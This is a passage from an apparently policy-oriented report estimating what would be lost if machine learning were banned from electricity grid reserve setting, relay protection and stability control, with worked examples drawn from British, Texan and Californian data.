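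The 650 MW figure is for NESO's own forecast in 2021. NESO does not say whether that forecast used ML, so the improvement does not cleanly measure what ML contributes. The improvement was also smaller against later competitors. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports that by 2024 the new forecast was about 40 percent more accurate than two others over horizons of up to eight hours.

Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) claims that the tool, now used in the control room, avoids at least £30 million a year in imbalance costs. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* repeats the figure and adds that it could reach £150 million by 2035 as solar capacity grows. Neither organisation shows a calculation. If the 417 MW improvement is an average over every hour of the year, it totals 3.65 million megawatt-hours,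 and the claimed saving is about £8 per megawatt-hour. That is believable, but the £30 million is still an estimate from the developer and its customer.

Kalair tested whether such a forecast would also reduce the reserve requirement by feeding it to the reserve models in place of NESO's own solar forecast. In an early test, two of the three upward models did not use the new point forecasts, which give a single figure for each half-hour. The 8 a.m. model used them and cut the requirement by another 133 MW, but its risk rose from 0.008 to 0.011. Even a perfect solar forecast, simulated with estimates of actual output, cut the six-hour model's requirement by only 64 MW and slightly raised its risk.

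Part of the explanation is in how errors add up. If the errors from different sources were independent and followed a bell curve, a risk of 0.003 would require

R = 2.75 × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the error from one source. Because the formula squares each term, the largest sources dominate. Take invented figures of 500 MW for solar and 1,300 MW for everything else together. R is then 3,830 MW. Cutting the solar error by 64 percent, to 180 MW, reduces R to 3,609 MW, a saving of only 6 percent. At night it saves nothing. Kalair found that wind, the time of day and the season mattered much more to the models than solar did.

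A point forecast also omits uncertainty, the most important information for setting reserve. The same point forecast of 6,000 MW of solar output may be nearly certain under a clear sky and very uncertain under broken cloud. Open Climate Fix therefore added probabilistic forecasts, which give a range. These saved another 85 MW with the six-hour model and another 98 MW with the 11 a.m. model. Kalair concluded that estimates of uncertainty were useful for setting reserve. However, the risk of each model rose by 0.002, or about 35 more half-hours a year with insufficient reserve. NESO cites the reduction of almost 100 MW without mentioning the added risk.

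These experiments may understate the value of the solar forecast. They changed the inputs to the reserve models, but apparently not the record of errors that the reserve had to cover. If the control room schedules generators from a better forecast, those errors shrink, and a reserve model retrained on the smaller errors would produce a lower reserve requirement.

### Correcting for distribution shift

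Tables and ML models both rely on past errors, which become a worse guide as the grid changes. ESO's tables fell short increasingly often from 2018 to 2021. NESO, which lists an ML model among its older products for forecasting national demand, acknowledged that the accuracy of its demand forecasts had been below standard. It gave the regulator an improvement plan in February 2025.

In *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026) measured the effect on ERCOT's grid in Texas and tested a correction. They trained gradient-boosted trees on data from 2022 and 2023 and simulated their use through 2024 and 2025. They aimed for upward and downward reserve each to fall short in 5 percent of hours. Although they refitted the trees every month, upward reserve fell short in 9.27 percent of hours.

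Their correction adds a margin to the model's estimate and adjusts it according to how often reserve has recently fallen short. For upward reserve the rule is

α(d+2) = α(d+1) + γ × (0.05 − M(d))

Here M(d) is the share of hours on day d in which upward reserve fell short, and α is a working risk level that sets the margin. The step size γ is 0.005. The operator looks back over 100 days, calculates how much the actual requirement exceeded the model's estimate in each hour, and sets the margin to the (1 − α) quantile of those amounts. A lower α gives a larger margin. The results of day d first affect the schedule for day d+2, because they are complete only after the deadline for day d+1.

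Suppose α is 0.05 and reserve falls short in 6 of 24 hours, so that M is 0.25. The rule lowers α by 0.005 × 0.20, to 0.049, and the margin grows a little. Each day with no shortfall then raises α by 0.00025, so four such days return it to 0.05.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues corrected the two directions separately, which reduced upward shortfalls to 4.85 percent of hours and downward shortfalls to 4.60 percent. Reserve therefore covered about 90 percent of hours, as intended. This took 14 percent more reserve, an average of 8,571 MW instead of 7,535 MW. The uncorrected model had used less reserve because it covered fewer hours than intended.

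The study also reports a saving of 5.3 percent, but this comes from a separate experiment with a different target. There the researchers controlled the average number of megawatts left uncovered, which gives more weight to large shortfalls. The update has the same form:

margin(d+2) = margin(d+1) + γ × (L(d) − budget)

where L(d) is the average uncovered amount on day d. The budget was 55 MW for shortages and 48 MW for surpluses. Without correction, the model left 73 MW of shortage uncovered and only 19 MW of surplus. The correction moved both close to budget and reduced total reserve from 9,536 to 9,027 MW, which is the 5.3 percent. All of the saving was in downward reserve. Upward reserve, which keeps the lights on, rose by 347 MW.

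The researchers prove that the method controls the long-run average whatever the weather does. For upward shortfalls over D days, they show that

average of M = 0.05 + (α at the start − α at the end) / (γ × D)

If α starts at 0.05, the average over the 731 days of the test cannot exceed about 6.6 percent. The proof assumes unlimited reserve whenever α drops below zero, which no operator can provide in practice. A target as strict as Britain's would also give the rule far fewer shortfalls to learn from. At a risk of 0.003, reserve falls short about once a week, whereas the Texan target allows more than one hour of shortfall a day in each direction.

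The correction itself does not require ML, since an engineer can do the update by hand and the proofs hold for any underlying forecast. An operator under a full ban could apply it to a lookup table, as long as the ban does not count adjusting one number from past results as learning. This combination, which Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues did not test, should meet its target on average, though probably with more reserve than an ML model would require.

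### Extreme weather

Shortfalls come in clusters, so a two-year average gives little indication of how bad the worst week was. Evans and colleagues found that the error in one half-hour is a very strong predictor of the error in the next, and that many of their model's largest shortfalls were adjacent in time. The British target allows 53 half-hours of shortfall a year. These could be brief incidents spread over the year or a little over 26 consecutive hours in one storm, which would be far more dangerous.

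A daily model has a clear advantage in a familiar kind of storm because it raises the reserve requirement when the forecast shows high and variable wind. A seasonal table can do so only through its wind allowance. Evans and colleagues checked ten of the periods in which ESO's tables had done worst, with shortfalls of several thousand megawatts, and the model fell short in only one, by 16 MW. This is weak evidence, however, because the different definitions of error have a particularly large effect on this comparison.

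The advantage may disappear in a storm unlike any in the training data. A decision tree uses thresholds, so if its highest threshold for wind speed is 20 metres per second, it gives the same answer at 25 as at 40. Gradient-boosted trees add up many such answers, so their recommendation stops rising beyond the range of the training data. Neural networks keep responding outside that range, but Evans and colleagues warn that their behaviour there can be less predictable. A table also fails to account for storms outside its data, but the engineers who maintain it know which years it covers and can add a margin by hand when a record storm is approaching.

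The adaptive correction reacts too slowly to help. If upward reserve fell short in every hour of a three-day storm, the Texan rule would lower α by about 0.014 in total, and the first part of that change would not reach the schedule until the third day.

Conventional forecasts have their own weakness in extreme weather. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, argue that linear models cannot capture how demand responds to temperature in extreme conditions, when accuracy matters most. In a heatwave, for example, each extra degree may add more demand than on an ordinary summer day. The argument is plausible, but Hong and Lee work for an AI company, and they compare only neural networks on the Californian data, not linear models. Engineers can also give a linear model a different slope for very hot days.

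Hong and Lee also show how an ML model can appear safer than it is. When they trained a model to avoid forecasting too little demand, its large errors became rarer, but its average forecast went from 109 MW too high to 1,862 MW too high. They call this "fake safety". The operator would in effect hold extra reserve all year without having decided to, and a simple rule could add the same reserve.

Neither the British reports nor the Texan study gives separate results for storms, heatwaves or cold spells. Anyone deciding on a full ban should ask the operator for these results, calculated with the same definition of error for both methods and tested only on days outside the training period.

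### Loss of money and loss of supply

A reserve shortfall rarely causes a blackout. According to the 2022 report, ESO's tables fell short more than once a day on average, yet the disconnection of August 2019 was the first in eleven years. When reserve runs out, operators turn to faster resources and emergency purchases. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues note that only a severe shortage could force operators to disconnect customers. The British models also leave out spare capacity that happens to be available on plants already running.

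An operator can therefore usually make up for a worse forecast by paying for more reserve. Evans and colleagues compared their model with the simplest possible rule, which holds the same amount of reserve in every half-hour. The constant rule fell short slightly less often than the model but needed more reserve on average. In normal conditions, ML mainly reduced the cost of a given level of reliability.

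The size of the bill depends on the price of reserve:

extra cost per year = price × extra reserve × 8,760 hours

At an assumed price of £10 per megawatt per hour, holding another 266 MW all year costs about £23 million, or less than £1 for each British household. This is similar in size to the £30 million saving claimed for the solar forecast. Adding the two could count some of the benefit twice, since a better solar forecast saves money partly by reducing the need for backup. The cost will probably grow as wind and solar do. Whether it is worth paying depends on the value of being able to shut AI down, which is a separate calculation.

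When an operator cannot buy any more reserve, the loss becomes one of supply. On a still winter evening with nearly every plant running, another 270 MW may not be available at any price. The operator then has to accept a higher risk of disconnecting customers, unless it paid years earlier for plants that stand idle most of the time. A cost estimate that multiplies an average saving by an average price leaves out these few evenings, which account for most of the danger. To estimate the loss of supply, an operator would have to count the hours when it could not have bought the extra reserve and calculate how much more often demand would have exceeded supply in those hours.

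Society's need to be able to switch AI off is also a weaker reason to exclude it from forecasting and reserve setting than from faster functions, because forecasts mostly lie outside the control path. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) describes a dashboard on which staff read the recommendations, and a plan to run the models in the background before relying on them. ESO also buys some reserve in a day-ahead auction. When that auction opened in March 2024, ESO planned to buy a flat 400 MW in each direction and to use the ML model to inform the amounts later. If officials switched off all AI at noon, the reserve for that afternoon would already be in place, and staff would have hours to set the next day's requirement from a table.

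The solar forecast is closer to real time and runs on Amazon's cloud, so a shutdown could remove it at once. But the control room must be able to manage without it, because the availability NESO reports, more than 99.5 percent, still allows for up to 44 hours a year without a forecast.

However, the forecasts could move closer to the control path and eventually come under a closed-loop ban. The original plan for the reserve models included automatically uploading their results to control-room systems.

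The substitute also has to be kept up to date. NESO now calls the tables the previous national methodology. They lost accuracy even when staff updated them every six months. If nobody has updated them since the changeover, they do not account for the solar and wind farms built since then, and an operator who had to use them would not know how much extra reserve to add.

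## Estimating what is lost in fault detection and protection

An operator can make up for a poor forecast by buying more reserve, but a relay acts, or fails to act, before anyone can correct it. Every ban except the safety-decision ban would keep ML out of relays. Few relays use ML today, so the loss depends mostly on how much better ML would do where conventional relays do badly.

### How conventional relays decide

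An overcurrent relay compares the current with a threshold. Most also wait before tripping, and the wait shortens as the current grows. One standard curve is

trip time in seconds = T × 0.14 / ((I/θ)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the current, θ the threshold and T a setting that the engineer chooses. With T = 0.1, a current of twice the threshold trips the breaker after 1 second, and ten times the threshold trips it after 0.3 seconds. Engineers give relays near the substation a larger T than relays further out. The relay closest to the fault then acts first, and a short circuit on one street does not disconnect the whole town.

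A distance relay divides voltage by current to get impedance, which during a short circuit is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. Suppose a 50-kilometre line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, or 20 ohms in all. A short circuit 30 kilometres away gives a reading of 12 ohms. With no fault, 230,000 volts and 1,000 amperes give 230 ohms. Engineers typically set the relay's first zone to trip at once below about 16 ohms, or 80 percent of the line, because measurement errors could otherwise make it trip for a fault on the next line. A second zone reaches past the far end of the line but waits a few tenths of a second before tripping. A third reaches further, waits longer, and backs up the protection on neighbouring lines.

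A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. A simple version of the rule is

trip if |I_in − I_out| > k × (I_in + I_out) / 2

If k = 0.3 and 1,000 amperes enter a line while 990 leave, the difference of 10 is far below the limit of about 300 and is probably measurement error. If only 400 leave, the difference is 600, which exceeds the limit of 210, so the relay trips. This method is very good at ignoring faults elsewhere, but on a long line it needs a fast communication link between the two ends.

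### Faults that resemble ordinary load

Conventional relays have most trouble with high-impedance faults, such as a live wire lying on dry ground. A 12,470-volt local line has about 7,200 volts between each wire and the ground. If the contact and the soil have a resistance of 500 ohms, only 14 amperes flow into the ground, while customers on the same line may be drawing 300. No overcurrent threshold can pick out the 14 amperes, and a distance relay measures little except the load. A differential relay could detect the missing current only if the utility measured the current drawn by every branch and transformer on the line.

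These faults rarely damage equipment, but PSRC notes that they can electrocute people and start wildfires. A wire lying still on the ground, a steady arc and an intermittent arc each affect the current differently.

Engineers have some conventional methods for finding fallen wires. A sensitive relay can add up the currents in the three wires and check for an imbalance, although houses connected to a single wire also create one, often of more than 14 amperes. Other relays check for the distorted waveform of an arc. A utility that pays for sensors and a fast communication network can even act before a broken wire lands. A wire takes about 1.4 seconds to fall 10 metres, and synchronised voltage measurements along the line can reveal the break within that time.

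Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid, cause a different problem because they supply little current during a fault. A rotating generator might feed 5,000 amperes into a nearby short circuit, but an inverter of the same size might feed only 1,200, which is too little to trip a relay set at 2,000. Distance relays also become less reliable, because the inverter's software shapes the fault current and some of the relay's calculations assume a rotating machine.

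PSRC says it is hard to find good relay settings with classical calculations where inverters dominate. This difficulty is spreading as more solar, wind and batteries, which typically connect through inverters, are added to the grid. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest annual review, describes rapid growth in all three during 2025.

Conventional remedies exist here too. Differential relays still work because they compare two currents, neither of which needs to be large. Grid operators can also require inverters to supply a specified current during faults, or install large spinning machines that provide fault current without generating power. Where a learned relay could have done the job with the existing sensors, the money spent on these remedies is part of the cost of banning AI from protection.

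### Why relays misoperate today

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 protection system operations on the North American high-voltage grid in 2024, or 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. A misoperation can be a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unnecessary trip, and most are unnecessary trips.

Regional misoperation rates appear to have changed little in 2025. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3 percent for the western grid in the last quarter (53 misoperations and 1,223 operations). In the Midwest, reliability manager Jake Bernhagen expected the 2025 rate to stay close to the previous year's nearly 6 percent (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*).

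The misoperation rate is a share of operations, so relays that correctly don't operate during a disturbance aren't counted. The rate can also rise because operations fall. In the north-east it rose from 8 to 12 percent in 2024, as misoperations rose from 145 to 191 and operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC thinks milder conditions and better upkeep probably explain the drop in operations.

Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations. In 2024, incorrect settings caused 26 percent of them, mistakes left behind by staff after working on equipment caused 9 percent, and design and logic errors caused 4 percent each, so human error accounted for 43 percent. The mix varies by region. In the West, settings cause 41 percent and relay failures 14 percent, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In ReliabilityFirst's region, which includes much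 of the Great Lakes, relay failures caused more misoperations (29 of 133) than incorrect settings did (23).

ML might help with all of these, but mostly from outside the relay.

| Problem | How ML might help | Does a protection ban rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | Proposing settings, or checking an engineer's, before anyone installs them | No, unless the ban also covers design work |
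| Mistakes left behind by staff | Comparing the installed device with the approved design, which ordinary software can also do | No |
| Failing relays | Predicting failures from the device's own records | No |
| A fault that looks like load | A learned classifier inside the relay | Yes |

The cause in the last row is not among the leading ones. But some settings labeled "incorrect" are compromises, because no single setting suits every state of the grid. A learned relay that adapted to the state of the grid could help in those cases, but a ban on AI in protection would forbid it.

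An example from Colombia shows how relay settings go wrong. A fault at a substation blacked out part of the grid, and a distance relay at the other end of a 115-kilovolt line did not trip. The utility found that the protection study had used the wrong line length, and corrected it to 6 kilometres. A line that short has an impedance of only about 2.6 ohms, so a few ohms of resistance in the fault itself can distort the relay's measurement.

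Engineers then used a program that generates candidate settings, simulates faults against each, scores the results and creates new candidates from the best. After 22 rounds, the best settings scored 50.2 percent on the program's own scale, compared with 27.8 percent for conventional settings. With those best settings, the protection would still have tripped immediately for some faults beyond the end of the line, so the engineers added a 0.1-second delay.

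PSRC presents this as one of two AI applications already in use. But the program uses evolutionary search and hand-written rules, including fuzzy rules, and none of its behaviour comes from fitting it to data, so a ban on ML would not affect it. A learned relay would not have avoided the original mistake either if its developers had trained it on simulations that used the wrong line length.

NERC's statistics cover the high-voltage grid, so they omit the faults that ML might help with most. Those faults are fallen wires, which are mostly on local networks.

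### From waveform to trip decision

A learned detector works in stages, as an early project at New York State Electric & Gas shows. In 1991 the utility's team built a neural network to recognise high-impedance faults. The equipment sampled the current in each wire 80 times per cycle, or 4,800 times a second, so a ten-second recording held 48,000 numbers per wire. That was far too many for a small network of that period.

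The next stage reduced them to features, a few quantities that carry the useful information. The software found the points where the current crossed zero, took the highest and lowest current in each cycle, and calculated how fast the values were changing. The rates of change were essential. Without them, the network's output when one wire of a 13-kilovolt line lay on ice was almost the same as for a healthy line, but including them made the two clearly different. This is likely because an arc flickers from cycle to cycle while ordinary load changes more smoothly.

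The last stage is the classifier. In its simplest form it multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A neural network chains many such units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for recordings labelled as faults and close to 0 for the rest. The team used more than 300 sets of field recordings and combinations of recordings.

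Someone still has to choose the value of p at which the breaker trips. A lower value catches more faults but causes more false trips, so the trade-off between dependability and security remains. ML helps only if p separates faults from harmless events better than the current alone does.

PSRC asks anyone who expects that two questions. If the learned relay uses the same features as the existing one, why would it classify better? If it uses abstract features with no clear relation to the physics, why would it keep working? Both questions have a fair answer for the New York detector, since the flicker of an arc is a physical effect that an overcurrent relay ignores. But that answer also supports the case against learned relays, because once engineers know that the rate of change matters, they can try writing a fixed rule for it.

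### Simulations, recordings and live service

PSRC's report, published in October 2023, describes detectors at very different stages of testing.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and location of faults on a local line | Simulations of one line | Simulations of the same line | 99.84 to 100 percent of fault types correct; average location error 54 to 73 metres |
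| Fault recogniser that checks whether relays were right to trip | 3,495 simulated events | 81 recorded events | Every fault recognised |
| Fallen-wire detector (New York, 1991) | Over 300 sets of field data | Field data | Clear separation for a wire on ice |
| Arc detector for reconnecting a line | Mostly simulations, plus many customers' fault records | In a commercial product; three recordings shown | Correct in all three |

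The near-perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence that the classifiers would work for protection. The researchers simulated 3,360 cases on a single line up to 4 kilometres long. Every case was a fault, and the classifiers only had to identify its type, so the test could not produce a false-trip rate. The highest fault resistance was 10 ohms, which is too low to represent fallen wires on dry ground. The researchers also did not test the classifiers on a second network.

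The recogniser in the second row was given a harder test, with data from four synchronised grid sensors at a utility in the south-western United States. The sensors recorded 1,013 usable disturbances between 2007 and 2010, but the utility's log identified only 84. The researchers trained their classifiers on simulations and tested them on 58 real faults and 23 real losses of generation. All the faults were recognisable, and each decision took less than 0.4 milliseconds.

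A perfect score on 58 faults is weak evidence of reliability. If a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. For 58 trials that is about 5 percent, so the detector could be missing one fault in twenty. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested all seven types of disturbance, using only simulations, because losing a generator and switching on a large load have similar effects on voltage and frequency. The researchers distinguished the two with a calculation based on the physics of the system.

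Real faults are too rare to supply much training data. PSRC cites the State Grid Corporation of China, which had about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line. At that rate, a single 100-kilometre line would take more than 900 years to produce 300 faults. Developers therefore borrow records from other lines or rely on simulations. PSRC warns that real faults often look different from simulated ones, and that published methods have transferred poorly from one network to another. A change in the grid's layout may require retraining, possibly with the relay out of service. Staging real faults to collect data is slow and expensive and can damage equipment, and many utilities are giving it up.

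Only the arc detector has reached a commercial product. The neural network in PSRC's illustration has just nine neurons. The detector shortens interruptions. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the time before reconnection from 1.2 to 0.5 seconds. The detector also helps avoid failed reconnections, after which the relay has to disconnect the whole line.

The same relay already runs two conventional algorithms that could substitute for this network, one based on the distortion of the voltage and the other on its phase angle. The relay now weighs their results together with the network's, and under a protection ban it would use those two alone. PSRC does not compare the relay's error rate with and without the network, so the loss could be anything from negligible to significant for lines with unusual arcs.

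The New York detector worked on field data in 1991, yet PSRC still listed this use as "emerging" 32 years later. PSRC describes widespread deployment of ML in protection as at a very early stage. It has since approved work on an updated report, and newer detectors may well do better. Their results would change the estimate only if they included a false-trip rate measured on networks the detectors were not trained on.

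### Rare faults and false trips

The false-trip rate matters so much because harmless disturbances vastly outnumber faults. Motors start, capacitors switch, and lightning strikes nearby without causing a short circuit. As an illustration with invented figures, take a network with 10 real faults and 10,000 harmless disturbances a year, and a detector that catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly trips for 0.1 percent of harmless disturbances:

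correct trips = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
false trips = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
share of trips that are correct = 9.9 / (9.9 + 10) = 50 percent

If one event in 1,000 is a fault, a detector can classify 99.9 percent of events correctly even though half of its trips are false. A device that never trips would also score 99.9 percent. According to PSRC, a scheme with a 99.9 percent success rate, installed across a major grid, would cause dozens of errors a day.

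Better detection barely changes the result, because catching every fault would add only one correct trip in ten years. The false-trip rate would have to fall to 0.011 percent, about a ninth of the original figure, for 90 percent of trips to be correct.

The 3/n rule gives the trial length a buyer should ask for. Showing a false-trip rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless disturbances without an error, which this network produces in less than four months. Showing a rate below 0.011 percent takes nearly three years. But confirming 99 percent detection takes about 300 real faults, or 30 years. A utility can therefore measure security on its own network in a reasonable time, but to measure dependability, it has to pool records with other utilities or rely on simulations.

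The harm from a false trip depends on the line. On a rural line through dry grass, one needless outage for every fallen live wire detected may be worth accepting. On a major transmission line, a false trip can start a blackout. Suppose three parallel lines carry 600 MW each and can safely carry 850 MW each. If a relay wrongly trips one, the other two have to carry 900 MW each. They heat up and sag, and if one touches a tree and trips, the last line has to carry all 1,800 MW.

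Distance relays can make this worse. As lines take on more current and the voltage sags, the impedance the relay calculates falls. The 230,000 volts and 1,000 amperes from the earlier example gave 230 ohms, but 180,000 volts and 3,000 amperes give 60 ohms. If the third zone reaches that far, the relay trips a line that has no fault. Engineers call this load encroachment, and PSRC says it occurred during most documented blackouts.

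NERC's figures are consistent with this. Misoperations occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission events it analysed for 2024 and in 46 of 70 the year before, on grids with almost no ML in protection. These counts include events that a misoperation merely accompanied, so they do not show that better relays would have prevented all of them.

ML could increase the danger if a utility installs the same learned model in hundreds of relays, because many of them may misclassify an unfamiliar disturbance at once. Copies of conventional software can also share a flaw, and PSRC notes that duplicating identical software does not make it more reliable, but it is easier to predict when a fixed rule will fail.

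### Fast-trip settings in California

California's largest experiment in preventing wildfires with relays uses conventional control. When fire risk is high, PG&E, the electricity company for much of northern and central California, makes its line protection faster and more sensitive. It does this by lowering θ and T in the overcurrent formula. A fault then releases less energy before the power goes off, so it is less likely to ignite dry grass.

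The measured benefit is large. PG&E states that lines with these settings in high-risk districts had 65 percent fewer reportable ignitions in 2024 than the 2018 to 2020 average. The programme protects 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. In 2025 the company had 57 reportable ignitions in those districts, the fewest on record, and only one burned 10 acres or more (PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*).

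The settings may not account for the full 65 percent, which comes from comparing years with different weather. PG&E also buried lines, strengthened poles, covered wires and cut back trees over the same period. A stricter test would compare similar lines with and without the settings on days of equal fire risk. Even so, the figure is based on thousands of miles of line in service, and none of the learned detectors in PSRC's report has comparable field evidence.

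These settings cause more outages. Lower thresholds make harmless disturbances more likely to trip a line, and shorter delays make it harder to ensure that the device nearest the fault acts first, so a single fault can cut off more customers. Outages also endanger people who rely on electrical medical equipment. In 2025, PG&E gave out over 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones to people who might lose power because of these settings or because of deliberate shutoffs in dangerous weather. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety told the company to develop its evaluation of how the settings affect safety (Energy Safety (2024)).

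PG&E's headline results include the ignitions avoided but not the outages added, and a decision needs both. Ordinary outage averages, such as those in PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026), do not isolate the added outages because they also reflect storms, maintenance and other changes on the grid. The useful figure is the number of extra outages and customer-hours without power per ignition avoided. A utility can estimate it by replaying recorded currents through both the normal and fast settings and counting the additional trips.

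The Californian results also limit how much a learned detector could add. If 65 of every 100 earlier ignitions no longer occur, it can prevent at most the other 35, and some of those will have causes that no relay can stop. It might gain more by preventing the same ignitions with fewer outages, since a good classifier would not trip the line for many of the disturbances that trip it now. PSRC's accounts of the New York detector and other examples don't demonstrate either gain. To measure them, utilities would have to run both methods on the same lines through at least one fire season.

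Fast-trip settings leave a gap that ML could help fill. They work well for ordinary short circuits, but the 14-ampere fault on dry ground may remain below even the lowered threshold. The state utility regulator's reports on PG&E therefore mention other tools alongside these settings. CPUC's *ISM Status Update Report 8* mentions several, including downed conductor detection, distribution fault anticipation and early fault detection. It is unclear from these names whether the software uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

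### Tripping, alerting and predicting

A ban on ML in protection would stop it from tripping breakers but still allow it to alert crews or predict which equipment will fail, and these uses may prevent more faults than a better relay could. According to Energy Safety (2026), PG&E's plan for 2026 to 2028 includes ML models that assess the health of its equipment so that it can repair or replace parts early. For example, a crew could replace a worn clamp before it fails and drops a live wire. The model's mistakes also do little harm, because a false alarm leads only to an unneeded inspection, and a clamp the model misses is still covered by routine inspections and relays.

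The recogniser trained on 3,495 simulations is also meant for alerts. It would monitor the grid while conventional relays did the tripping, and alert operators whenever a relay tripped without a recognisable fault. Measurement and communication add an estimated delay of 50 to 130 milliseconds, which is too long for the fastest protection but short enough for warning an operator. PSRC says misoperations take minutes to hours to develop into large-scale instability, so the tool could limit the damage from a false trip. It could not cause a false trip itself, and a ban on AI in protection would allow it.

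Using alerts instead of automatic trips also makes the base-rate problem manageable. In the invented example, the detector produced about 20 trips a year, half of them false. If it sent alerts instead, the false detections would lead to about ten wasted call-outs a year, and no customer would lose power by mistake.

An alert is too slow for a live wire in dry grass, which can start a fire within seconds, while a crew may need an hour to arrive. A ban on AI in protection could do the most harm on lines where conventional relays cannot detect the fault and waiting for a person is dangerous. The harm to estimate is what the fault causes between the alert and the moment someone cuts the power. A control room that can open the breaker remotely reduces that delay to a minute or two, if an operator is willing to act on alerts that are wrong half the time.

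An inspector enforcing the ban would have to check the wiring and configuration as well as the software, because a detector that sends messages to a crew becomes a protection device once someone connects its output to the breaker.

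## Estimating what is lost in stability and plant control

A relay protects one line or machine, but a grid can also fail as a whole. A grid is stable if its frequency and voltages settle at safe values after a disturbance. Engineers maintain stability mostly with fixed rules, and researchers have tried for years to replace some of those rules with ML. A protection ban would rule out learned software that disconnects customers in an emergency. A closed-loop ban would also rule out learned controllers that adjust voltages or switch lines by themselves. Only a full ban would also rule out learned tools that warn operators of instability.

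### Frequency, voltage and loss of step

The British disconnection of August 2019 was a frequency problem. Generation fell short of demand, and the machines slowed down.

Voltage can also get out of control. After a short circuit on a hot day, for example, the motors in air conditioners may stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for many seconds. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so each area needs its own sources.

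Generators can also lose step with each other. The power that flows between two groups of generators is roughly

power = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the reactance of the lines between them (their opposition to alternating current), and δ is the angle by which one group is ahead of the other. At 30 degrees, the flow is half its maximum. If the leading group speeds up, δ grows and the group sends out more power, which slows it down again. Beyond 90 degrees this effect reverses, and at 120 degrees the flow is back down to 87 percent of the maximum. A swing can briefly pass 90 degrees and still recover. If δ keeps growing, protection has to separate the two groups.

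### Conventional defences and the cases behind their settings

Governors respond to frequency, and automatic voltage regulators hold a generator's voltage at a set value by adjusting the current in its electromagnet. If these are not enough, relays disconnect customers when frequency or voltage drops below fixed thresholds. Many grids also have remedial action schemes, which are pre-programmed responses to particular failures. For example, a scheme might disconnect a certain power plant if two particular lines trip while the region is exporting more than 2,000 MW.

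Engineers choose all these settings by simulating possible failures, but they can't simulate every combination. A grid with 186 lines and 62 generators has 30,628 possible pairs of failures. At an assumed 15 seconds per simulation, running every pair under 1,000 different patterns of supply and demand would take one processor more than 14 years. Engineers therefore simulate a selection of cases and look for settings that work acceptably across them.

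Those settings may fit other cases badly. Relays set for a hot afternoon with many stalled motors may disconnect customers on a cool day, when the voltage might have recovered by itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) point out that under-voltage relays act quickly, but those in different substations do not communicate, so together they may disconnect more customers than necessary.

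### Predicting whether the grid would survive a failure

Control rooms run software that repeatedly calculates what would happen if a component failed. The fast versions check only the flows and voltages after the grid has settled. Checking whether the grid would settle requires a slower simulation of the seconds after the failure. A learned classifier can replace much of that simulation.

Developers first simulate thousands of combinations of operating conditions and failures, and label each one stable or unstable. They then train a model to predict the label from quantities the control room measures, such as voltages, line flows and generator outputs. In service, the model estimates the probability of instability for every failure on a list, and the operator runs a full simulation of each failure whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

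Using a classifier to choose which failures to simulate can save a lot of time. In an invented example, a grid has 30,000 possible failures, 30 of them dangerous, and the classifier catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. That leaves about 630 to simulate, which takes a minute and a half instead of 75 minutes at 15 seconds each on 100 processors. However, if the classifier's errors are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that it misses at least one dangerous failure. So a classifier that catches 99 percent of dangerous failures can't certify by itself that a grid is safe.

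Errors in the simulations can also make the labels wrong. Before Spain's blackout in April 2025, the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), the investigators' static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of this rise. A classifier trained on simulations with the same flaw would have rated the grid safer than it was.

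Under a full ban, operators would still have faster options than full simulation. Albustami and Taha built a fast screening method with no ML in it. It simplifies the grid's equations around its current state and calculates whether an event would push the voltage at any power plant high enough to trip the plant's relay. When tested against full simulations of 185 events on four test grids, it flagged all 55 dangerous events, raised five false alarms, and ran 9 to 42 times faster.

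A trained classifier would be faster still, and developers can train one for any kind of instability they can simulate. Albustami and Taha's method covers only chains of overvoltage trips, mostly within one or two seconds of the event. Banning learned classifiers would therefore give up the extra speed and coverage they offer over methods like this one. To measure that loss, a utility would have to run a classifier and such a method on the same list of failures and count the dangerous ones each missed.

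### Learning to disconnect customers in an emergency

The best-documented attempt to train a controller for grid emergencies is HADREC, which the US Department of Energy funded from 2019 to 2022. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) led the project, working with Google and the western utility PacifiCorp. Vu and colleagues describe how an early version of the controller works.

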